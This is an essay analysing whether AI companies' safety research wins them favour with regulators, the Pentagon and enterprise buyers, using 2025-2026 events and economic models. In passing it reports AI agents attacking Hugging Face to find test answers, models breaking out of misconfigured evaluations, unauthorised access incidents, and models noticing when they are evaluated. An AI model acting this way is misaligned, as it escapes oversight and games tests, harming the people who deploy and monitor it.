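Safety research may also lead to lighter enforcement. An agency with few inspectors will send them where it expects trouble, and it may expect less trouble at a company that pays people to find its own faults. But those researchers write down what they find, and the agency can demand the documents.

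Finally, a law may burden a company's rivals more than the company itself. If the law requires tests that cost $50 million a year, a company whose safety team already runs them pays nothing extra, while a competitor without such a team pays the full amount. The first company gains only if the competitor then raises prices, slows down or gives up. A start-up might do so, but the expense would hardly affect Meta.

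A company can't easily pursue all of these together. To avoid a law, it has to tell officials that voluntary work is enough, but to get a law that hurts its rivals, it has to tell them that voluntary work isn't enough.

### How companies gained from voluntary clean-ups

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that cut pollution voluntarily to forestall a law. The companies act first. Consumers see what they have done and decide whether a campaign for stricter rules is worth the cost. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. In a simplified version, let *G* be what a strict law would be worth to consumers, *V* what the voluntary cuts are already worth to them, and *F* the cost of a campaign. Consumers campaign only if:

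> G − V > F

Suppose the law is worth $50 million to consumers and a campaign for it costs them $30 million. If the companies do nothing, consumers campaign and come out $20 million ahead. If the companies make cuts worth $21 million, the law would add only $29 million, which is less than the campaign costs. If campaigning cost $60 million, the companies could ignore the threat. If it cost $1 million, they would have to make cuts worth nearly as much as the law, and they might prefer to risk a campaign.

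In a 1998 draft, Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads companies to cut pollution, using releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation yet required it. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and used a two-stage statistical method to allow for the possibility that heavy pollution may itself drive people to join. States with proportionally more members had lower releases. Companies seem to respond to the threat of a law, but the data can't show how many laws they avoided, because campaigns that never started can't be observed.

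Safety research fits this model badly. Consumers in the model can see the cuts and benefit from them immediately, whereas a paper on alignment theory doesn't benefit them yet. They might still overestimate its value, as critics of safety-washing complain. Forestalling a law also benefits the whole industry. If Congress decided not to regulate AI because of Anthropic's research, Meta and xAI would benefit without paying for any of it. In the model, companies can forestall a law in more cases when they coordinate, which suggests that a single company has too little incentive to do so alone.

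Some safety research may even increase the chance of regulation. From 1987, the federal government made companies disclose their releases of toxic chemicals, and Maxwell and colleagues cautiously interpreted their results as a sign that this publicity had made regulation more likely. Publishing an experiment in which a model lies to its developers could have a similar effect.

The best-known evidence on enforcement comes from a voluntary programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1991. It invited companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, and it had no penalties. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. It concluded that companies that joined faced less scrutiny afterwards and that the prospect of this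 reward helped persuade them to join, although the EPA had insisted that joining was "enforcement neutral".

Inspectors' habits make this hard to measure. A company that had unusually many inspections in 1990 would probably have had fewer in 1993 whatever it did, and such companies also had the most to gain by joining. Innes and Sam therefore estimated joining, pollution, inspections and enforcement in separate equations. This is much better than comparing inspections before and after joining, but it can't rule out every hidden difference between companies. Companies probably didn't join for publicity, since even a researcher needed some effort to find out which ones had joined.

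This suggests that regulators reward voluntary effort even when they deny it, but it applies less directly to AI safety research. The manufacturers had promised to reduce the same pollution that inspectors were looking for, and more than 82% of those that joined set specific targets. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be a promise to reduce dangerous incidents. A promise to study deception in AI models is less similar, and AI regulators so far make few routine visits that they could cancel as a reward.

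Timothy Werner's *Gaining Access by Doing Good* (2015) used testimony before Congress to measure companies' access to policymaking, and found that large companies with better social reputations testified more. Testimony is an imperfect measure, because committees also call in companies to criticize them, and a witness may not change anyone's mind. Still, the result supports the modest claim that legislators prefer to hear from companies with which they can respectably associate.

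Caroline Flammer's *Competing for Government Procurement Contracts* (2018) has the strongest design of these studies. Well-run companies may be good at both social responsibility and winning contracts, so a simple comparison would mislead. Flammer therefore used state laws that let directors consider the interests of employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. These laws led some companies to become more socially responsible for reasons largely unrelated to their contracts. Those companies won more government contracts as a result, and the effect was stronger for complex contracts and for suppliers that officials didn't yet know well.

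Frontier AI was complex and new to most government departments in 2025, so Flammer's result gives a reason to expect a benefit there. But that result concerns a company's whole social record, and a research team is at most a small part of that.

### Testing agreements and company frameworks

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test advanced models. Both began as "AI safety institutes". In August 2024 the American one signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The two institutes then jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them.

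In return, the company gets help from government testers who may know things about weapons that no private laboratory is allowed to know, and who become familiar with its staff and methods. A safety team makes this easier by answering the testers' questions.

The kind of safety team a company has may matter less. OpenAI signed its agreement with the American institute three months after it disbanded the Superalignment team. It still employed people who could test models for dangerous abilities, and that was apparently enough. The institute wanted early access to leading models and competent people to deal with, and it didn't require research on controlling superhuman AI.

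Inviting testers in can also reveal problems that a company interested only in its reputation might prefer not to know about. The UK institute, for example, reported one of Anthropic's four incidents of unauthorised access.

Company safety frameworks have had a clearer influence on law, effectively serving as a first draft for later rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy describing which dangerous abilities in a model would require stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar documents. The European Union's 2025 code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with its AI Act, calls for the makers of the most capable models to write such a framework. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish one, and New York's RAISE Act also requires written safety protocols.

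AI companies' safety frameworks are probably the best example of their safety work getting governments to listen. The frameworks depend on research into dangerous abilities, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But a company that has promised to test every model before release can't release anything without that research, so it counts as product work or something very close to it. Research with no product in view has helped companies' standing with governments less directly, mainly by making it respectable for officials to worry about losing control of AI.

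### Did weaker laboratories get less?

If safety research earned these benefits, companies that did less of it should have received fewer of them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded the companies' overall safety in July 2025. Its grades cover much more than research, but they give a rough ranking.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
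| Safety grade, July 2025 | C+ | C | C− | D | D |
| First US testing agreements, August 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pentagon awards of up to $200m, summer 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety chapter of the EU code, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The companies with the two best grades were the first to make testing agreements, which fits the prediction. They also had some of the most capable models, which would have interested testers anyway.

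The Pentagon's awards don't fit well with the idea that safety research improves a company's standing with governments. xAI received an award with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, within a week of its chatbot Grok praising Hitler. Meta got no such award, but it was already letting government agencies use its models for free. Meta also chose not to sign the EU's AI code of practice.

Contracts with equal ceilings may still lead to unequal spending, so payments under each contract would be a much better test than the ceilings. Anthropic has said it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its reputation for care may have helped, but it also had partners, Palantir and Amazon, that already sold to defence and intelligence agencies.

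### The charge of regulatory capture

By autumn 2025 the White House had begun to treat Anthropic's safety advocacy as a reason to distrust the company. In October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In regulatory capture, an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

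Sacks claimed that Anthropic wanted rules that would burden its rivals. The claim has some merit, because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which made other large companies do what it already did. A company in that position should expect people to question its motives.

But SB 53 is of little use for hurting start-ups. It requires a published framework only from developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of compute. OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, and Meta and xAI had published versions of their own. Any competitive advantage must have been tiny. Innes and Sam hypothesized a similar motive in pollution control, that companies that do a lot of research may volunteer to cut pollution to bring about standards that hurt their rivals. They reported evidence that companies wanted to escape scrutiny, boycotts and new laws, but didn't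 list hurting rivals among their findings.

Anthropic had also opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which put it at odds with an administration that wanted fewer rules. A company trying to capture its regulators would be unlikely to oppose the most powerful ones, though Anthropic may have misjudged them.

Ellen accused companies of using safety research to avoid strict rules, while Sacks thought Anthropic used safety to bring about such rules. Both could be right about different companies or laws, but the same law can't be evidence for both claims.

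### How Anthropic became a supply-chain risk

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Talks collapsed in February 2026. Nolan reports that Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

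Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by a 2–1 vote.

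The two courts largely agreed about Anthropic's character. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Lin read the law she was applying as requiring a bad motive and found none. The judges in Washington didn't dispute that finding, but the majority held that the law before them required no such motive. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but based its decision on what Anthropic did.

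A reputation for good intentions may therefore have helped Anthropic in San Francisco, where motive mattered, but not in Washington. Even in San Francisco, that reputation could have come from something other than research. Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not allow, which is good evidence of honesty whether or not the company has an alignment team.

The majority in Washington relied on two episodes. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and the company had complained that an operation under discussion would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused requests during active operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after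 deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

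The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called the company's Mythos model a separate national security matter because it was so good at finding and fixing software weaknesses. The government made exceptions because of what the models could do, and nobody seems to have suggested making one because of the company's safety research.

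In June the government also placed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models and later lifted them. The company's safety research didn't prevent the restrictions, though they might have lasted longer without it.

### Research, restrictions and lobbying

Michael said on CNBC in November that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms because they ruled out managing a battlefield and developing weapons, which much of his supply chain does. His complaint was about usage restrictions, while Sacks had earlier complained about lobbying. Neither objected to interpretability research or to experiments on deceptive models.

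The losses from the dispute shouldn't count against Anthropic's safety team. The dispute would almost certainly have gone the same way if Anthropic had closed its alignment team in January 2026 but kept its terms of use. Dropping the two restrictions would probably have made the talks succeed, even with every researcher still in place. By the same reasoning, the team can't take credit for goodwill that Anthropic won through its frameworks or its lobbyists.

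Safety research and product behaviour aren't completely separate. Companies train models to refuse requests with methods that came out of safety research, such as RLHF, and the judges in Washington treated Anthropic's control over Claude's behaviour as part of the risk. A developer that gets better at aligning a model with its own wishes may alarm a customer who wants something different. But this concerns methods already in the product.

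The same founders chose both the research and the restrictions. A company whose leaders fear AI enough to fund ten years of alignment theory is more likely to refuse to help build autonomous weapons. An outsider comparing companies would find that those with more safety research had worse relations with the Pentagon, even though the research had not damaged those relations.

OpenAI's experience suggests that even the content of the restrictions doesn't fully explain the dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contracts also bar mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, yet the company has kept working with the Pentagon. Its contracts may leave the military more room than this summary implies. OpenAI also says that companies should inform such decisions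 rather than make them alone, a position military leaders would find more agreeable. It has hired Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence, to lead its national security strategy. Hiring people who know the Pentagon is a more direct way to be heard there than publishing papers on alignment.

Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that companies will be reluctant to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, a cautious company would drop its restrictions and keep its researchers. Research that ships no product may be the politically safest kind of safety work, because it doesn't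 restrict what officials can do. It could appeal to a company that wants to look responsible without a conflict, although officials also have little reason to reward work that doesn't affect them.

### What good standing is worth

According to Anthropic's prospectus, government contracts account for less than 1% of revenue. At the third-quarter 2026 pace, that is less than $672 million a year. With the worked example's 40% margin, losing all of that revenue would cost the company less than $270 million a year.

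Even if every government contract depended entirely on the example's $300 million safety team, the contracts wouldn't cover the team's cost. The calculation is a little unfair to the team, because the dispute had already cut federal business by then, and the federal share might otherwise have grown. It also leaves out contractors that can't use Claude in their Pentagon work.

Permission to sell is worth far more to Anthropic than government contracts. If a restriction on new models cost it 10% of its sales for one month, it would lose about $560 million in revenue, nearly as much as the most it could earn from governments in a year. At a 40% margin, Anthropic would have to lose its government contracts for more than 18 years, or 10% of all sales for almost two years, to match the $5 billion loss in the example. A safety team that made such a restriction even slightly less likely could be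 valuable, but nobody knows whether alignment research does this, and the June restrictions are not encouraging.

The prospectus also warns of political backlash. Nolan reports that Anthropic thinks its fight with the Pentagon might bring "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, partly by making other customers hesitate. She also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. These warnings are weak evidence of how likely the harms are, but they show that Anthropic told investors its relations with the government could cost it money, even when its reputation for safety was as strong as it had ever been.

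Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion from investors and began trading on 19 November while the designation was in force, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The next morning, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Its shares, which had closed at $97.17, were trading at around $87.63 before the market opened. For a company worth almost $2 trillion, that fall of about 10% is close to $200 billion, much more than any other sum in this dispute. But Michael was repeating a position that investors already knew, and the shares had fallen from $115.10 the day before he spoke. New shares often swing like this, and his remarks may have had nothing to do with the drop.

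### Do governments tell the companies apart?

A company can earn better standing than its rivals only if officials notice how it differs from them. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency had been investigating the AI industry as a whole. In October the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The two companies had the best safety grades in 2025.

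That is roughly the reverse of what Innes and Sam found among manufacturers. Size may explain the difference, since the two companies lead the market. Both had also reported break-ins by their own models. A company that searches for such incidents and publishes them gives investigators leads they wouldn't get from a company that never looks. If regulators pursue companies mainly for what they disclose, safety research could increase the chance of enforcement.

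Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source who says the subpoenas also ask for marketing materials. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so advertising models as safe adds to a company's risk of FTC action. That risk is greatest for the company that has made safety its brand.

State prosecutors have been less even-handed. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over alleged breaches of consumer-protection law, and California's attorney general sued it in November over its testing practices. Perhaps they regard Anthropic as more careful. But OpenAI also has far more ordinary consumers, and its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so prosecutors would have had reason to sue it regardless of either company's research.

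The White House accord treats the companies alike. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Nvidia is best known for selling chips, so the government evidently didn't choose companies by their alignment research.

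At a meeting on 3 December, all six accepted the same deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will check that the models don't enter other systems unexpectedly. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

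Anthropic and OpenAI should find this cheaper than xAI, because they already employ people who know how to monitor a model's alignment. If officials base the minimum standards on methods from one company's research, that company will gain a little more. But a common minimum can make a good safety team less distinctive, since every signatory can say it has controls, an auditor and a committee.

The White House has been considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would make weak controls riskier for companies, and auditors' reports could give officials their first regular comparison of the six companies. But auditors would be checking how well a company controls its current models, so research on models that don't exist yet would earn credit only if an auditor chose to ask about it.

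## Trust among enterprise buyers

At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic sells about $68 billion of AI a year, more than 99% of it to customers other than governments. With the 40% margin from the worked example, a $300 million safety team would pay for itself through those customers alone if it raised sales to them by only 1.1%. But an increase of that size would be far too small to spot in the accounts of a company whose revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters.

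### Research as a costly signal

A business can test how well a model writes code, but neither the business nor the model's maker can fully test how the model will behave in situations nobody has thought to try. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic warned investors that its models may notice when the company is evaluating them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A buyer may therefore judge a model partly by the company behind it, and take safety research as a sign that the company is careful in general.

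Any company can claim to be careful. A costly signal is an action that is credible because a company that lacks the advertised quality would find it too expensive to copy. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can be good evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to earn.

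Expensive safety research doesn't show enterprise buyers that an AI company is careful if a careless company can hire alignment researchers for the same money. The research is a greater burden for the careless company only if good researchers demand extra pay to work there, or if their findings could harm it more.

Suppose a research programme costs $20 million, and a company gains $50 million in profit if buyers think it is careful. The researchers may publish whatever they discover. At a careful company there is a 5% chance that they publish something that costs it $100 million in lost business, and at a careless one the chance is 40%. On average, the programme then costs the careful company $25 million and the careless one $60 million. Only the careful company comes out ahead, so buyers can reasonably trust a company that has such a programme. The signal works when:

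> cost to a careful company < profit from buyers' trust < cost to a careless company

The careless company can cut the programme's cost to $20 million by forbidding its researchers to publish bad news, and buyers then learn nothing from the programme. The research also stops being a useful signal once trust is worth more than $60 million, because the careless company will then pay the full cost. Earning $60 million at a 40% margin takes $150 million of extra sales, or about 0.2% of what Anthropic now sells in a year. A start-up could hardly have afforded to fund research for show in 2023, but any large AI company could today.

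Safety-washing therefore hurts careful companies as well as buyers. Few purchasing managers can tell a serious alignment paper from a superficial one. Say half of sellers are careful, and 90% of the careful ones publish safety research, compared with 30% of the careless ones. A buyer who sees that a seller publishes can raise their estimate that it is careful from 50% to 75%. If careless sellers start publishing as often as careful ones, the estimate falls back to 50%, and the careful companies are paying for research that no longer sets them apart.

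Some other signals are harder to fake. A seller that promises to compensate customers for damage its models cause will lose far more if those models are unsafe, and the promise protects the buyer in a way that a research paper can't. A company also loses revenue when it holds back a finished model, but promising to hold one back costs it nothing until it has to keep the promise. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident in their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn a similar promise.

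### What customers check for themselves

A bank buying a chatbot will ask whether it reveals account details, whether a customer can trick it into approving a refund, how often it breaks down and where the supplier stores the conversations. These are product safety questions, and the bank's staff can check much of this before signing a contract. Some methods that began as safety research, such as RLHF, help make products safer in these ways.

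Research on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet doesn't help the bank with any of this. The bank's directors may worry about an AI catastrophe, but choosing a careful supplier wouldn't protect the bank from one caused by a careless company. They also have little reason to care what their supplier will be like in five years if they can replace it next month. Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and publishes data on what its customers spend on AI, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that companies find it increasingly easy to switch between models, and that their contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are not very restrictive. For a buyer like this bank, research on future systems is useful mainly as a signal about the product on sale now.

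The biggest spenders probably need that signal least. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), found that 1% of businesses bring OpenAI and Anthropic 80% of their revenue, and that most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending he could assign to a department in October. A programmer can give two models the same bug and see which fixes it. A signal of care should be more useful in customer service, where a model may embarrass the company publicly. Customer service's share of that spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Kharazian expects these departments to be good candidates for cheaper and faster models.

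Customers' known complaints about Anthropic also concern the product, and none seems to be about a lack of alignment theory. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* (2026) lists the threats that Ramp's economist saw to the company's lead, including pricing that rewards heavy use even when a cheaper model would do, and service that had deteriorated because Anthropic was short of compute. Uber had already spent its whole AI budget for 2026 on Claude. Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to several models that people disliked and partly to the data-retention terms of its Fable model. Data handling is a matter of product safety, so the reaction to those terms is some evidence that buyers respond to product safety.

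### What Anthropic told investors about its customers

Anthropic does not say in its prospectus how many customers choose Claude because of the company's reputation for safety. The phrase "to the extent enterprises are attracted" by its safety positioning could refer to a great many customers or hardly any. The company believes the market "will reward" trustworthy AI, but that is only a prediction, and it admits that the returns on safety spending are unclear. These statements are much weaker than what Amodei told *Fortune*. Lawyers prefer weak claims, but they would presumably have let Anthropic cite a customer survey if it had a good one.

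The evidence for model quality is much clearer. Models that Anthropic had released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Ramp's figures for July, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, are similar. Of the spending on the ten Claude models he lists, less than 5% went to the three released in 2025. These figures show that a good reputation couldn't sell old models for long, but customers might still choose the newest Claude over the newest GPT because they trust Anthropic.

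The prospectus describes other ways of winning customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company as saying that people who try Claude on their own "become advocates within their organizations". These advocates recommend a product they have used. Sales through big technology partners made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. A hospital that buys Claude through Amazon may know very little about Anthropic and rely instead on Amazon's reputation and its contract with Amazon.

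Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from existing customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months was about 13 times that of a year earlier. If the two figures cover comparable periods, these customers brought in roughly two-thirds of the revenue. They already had a year's experience of Claude, so a signal of trustworthiness should have mattered less to them than to first-time buyers. Trust may still have affected how much work they were willing to give it.

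### Asking buyers why they choose

The most relevant survey comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In the autumn of 2024 it surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers, and the most common reason for moving to a new model was security and safety, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. This is weak evidence that buyers value safety research, because a single option covered both security and safety. An IT manager who feared a leak of customer records could have picked it without having heard of alignment. Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing it, and Menlo profits if Anthropic's customers value safety, which Anthropic is known for.

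Menlo has since estimated that Anthropic gets 40% of what businesses spend on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to a newsletter by kcalhoon. The newsletter credits Anthropic's rise to Claude Code and a 54% share of the coding market. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives another explanation, Anthropic's early focus on business customers.

Larger surveys mostly cover whether companies use AI, not why they chose a supplier. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes one by the consultancy McKinsey, which had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Benaich is an investor, but he has no obvious reason to favour one answer to that question.

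As with researchers choosing jobs, a survey would reveal more if buyers had to choose between offers. Each offer would state a price, an accuracy score, the rules for storing data and whether the seller funds long-term alignment research. If buyers chose the seller that funds the research half the time when its offer cost 2% more and was otherwise identical, the research would be worth about 2% of the price to them, though their answers would still be hypothetical. AI companies could run such a survey in a week, but no published one seems to exist.

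### Safety ratings and market share

If buyers rewarded safety, companies with better safety ratings should have more customers, other things being equal. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best safety grade, a third of a grade ahead of second-placed OpenAI. Three months later, 40.6% of the businesses on Ramp were paying OpenAI and 16.6% were paying Anthropic. By October 2026, OpenAI still had 40.6% but Anthropic had 44.8%, as Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports. The small difference in grades is unlikely to explain much of OpenAI's earlier lead or Anthropic's later one.

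Menlo's spending figures fit better. They rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the same order as the grades, but with only three companies, that would happen by chance one time in six.

xAI's recent growth is harder to reconcile with buyers who care about ratings. It now trades as SpaceXAI, and the share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone, to 6.3%. Kharazian credits its coding product and a popular agent, and thinks it could become the next Anthropic. Its low grade may be one reason why its share is still small, though it was also late to sell to businesses.

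Ramp's data cover more than 85,000 American businesses, but they aren't a random sample. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, points out that many are technology companies and fast-growing firms. Such companies may care less about a supplier's caution than an insurer or a hospital would. Ramp also revises its figures, including its initial estimate of 14.3% for Anthropic's share in October 2025, so comparing numbers from different editions can show growth that didn't happen.

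### The withdrawn pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A pause could have cost the company much more than any research team does, so for a buyer who believed the old promise, it was stronger evidence that Anthropic cared about safety than alignment papers were. Withdrawing it should therefore have damaged that buyer's trust more than closing a research team would have.

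Safety research has not visibly hurt Anthropic's business. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that the share of Ramp's business customers paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 points to 34.4% in April, passing OpenAI's share for the first time. Galaxus' *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter.

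This is decent evidence that few customers left over the pledge, but not that customers are indifferent to safety. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* notes that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation also came in late February. Anthropic gave up one principle at about the same time as it was heavily penalized for keeping another, so customers who followed the news may have thought more highly of the company overall. Some may even have welcomed the new policy, because a supplier that might pause could leave them without the latest model. Claude was also getting much better at programming during this period, which gave customers another reason to stay.

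Anthropic's sales are also growing so fast that a loss big enough to pay for a safety team could go unnoticed. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. If it would have grown by 150% with the pledge still in place, withdrawing the pledge cost the company around $250 million of sales in three months, or $100 million of profit at a 40% margin. Over a year, the lost profit would more than cover the cost of the team in the worked example.

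### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed its models' break-ins on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed those of its own models on 30 July. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) argued that such attacks had already damaged some trust among the public and perhaps investors, but gave no figures.

Sales show little sign that customers punished AI companies for damage done by their agents. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic's rose by 47%, to $16.96 billion. OpenAI's growth had sped up since the previous quarter, while Anthropic's had slowed to a third of its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's agents had done less damage.

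OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently, so comparing their revenue takes some care. The press put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) at about $70 billion in September, but the reported figure was $50 billion in October. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to partner sales. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts all $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

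By OpenAI's method, the right figure is $50 billion. This is consistent with quarterly revenue of $10 billion, because the annualised figure describes the end of a quarter in which sales were growing fast. Raising the $10 billion in the same proportion gives $14 billion, so Anthropic's sales were probably about 20% higher than OpenAI's on a like-for-like basis, rather than 70%. The choice of method hardly affects growth rates, as long as the partners' share of sales stays steady.

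New models seem to have shifted far more business spending than the break-ins did. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* chart of how businesses divided their spending between the two companies. OpenAI made its biggest gain within a few months of its worst incident. Its share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, and has since dropped to the mid-30s.

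OpenAI's growth then stopped. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the *Journal*'s sources largely blamed the cool reception of its next model, GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The stall also began just after OpenAI disclosed further incidents and paused some of its training, so lost trust may have contributed, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of a weak model.

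The slowdown in businesses' spending on AI in August and September does not appear to reflect alarm, because alarmed customers would use AI less, and the number of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) that businesses bought kept rising. Spending on tokens through Ramp jumped by 42% in July, then grew by only 1.5% over August and September together. Anthropic's part of that spending fell by 13% in September. Ramp attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices. In October, spending on AI rose by 1.65% while the average price per token fell by 21%, which implies that usage grew by more than a quarter.

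Customers' contracts were loose enough to let them leave, so the fact that they didn't leave in large numbers means more than it would in an industry with five-year deals. They may also have seen little reason to leave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test, and Anthropic's models had broken out during misconfigured evaluations, so a company using Claude to sort invoices could reasonably conclude that its own systems were in no more danger than before. Switching between the two leading suppliers would also have made little sense, because both were in the news for the same failing.

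Even if customers had left en masse, that would have been poor evidence that long-horizon research benefits AI companies, because the customers would have been reacting to what the models did rather than to research. Research could have helped prevent the break-ins, but it would then count as product safety work.

Ramp knows which industries its customers are in, so it could separate the effect of trust from that of model quality better than the totals allow. Insurers and software start-ups could buy the same models at the same prices in August. If insurers cut their use of Claude and GPT after the disclosures and start-ups didn't, model quality couldn't easily explain the difference.

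## Whether the explanation can still be tested

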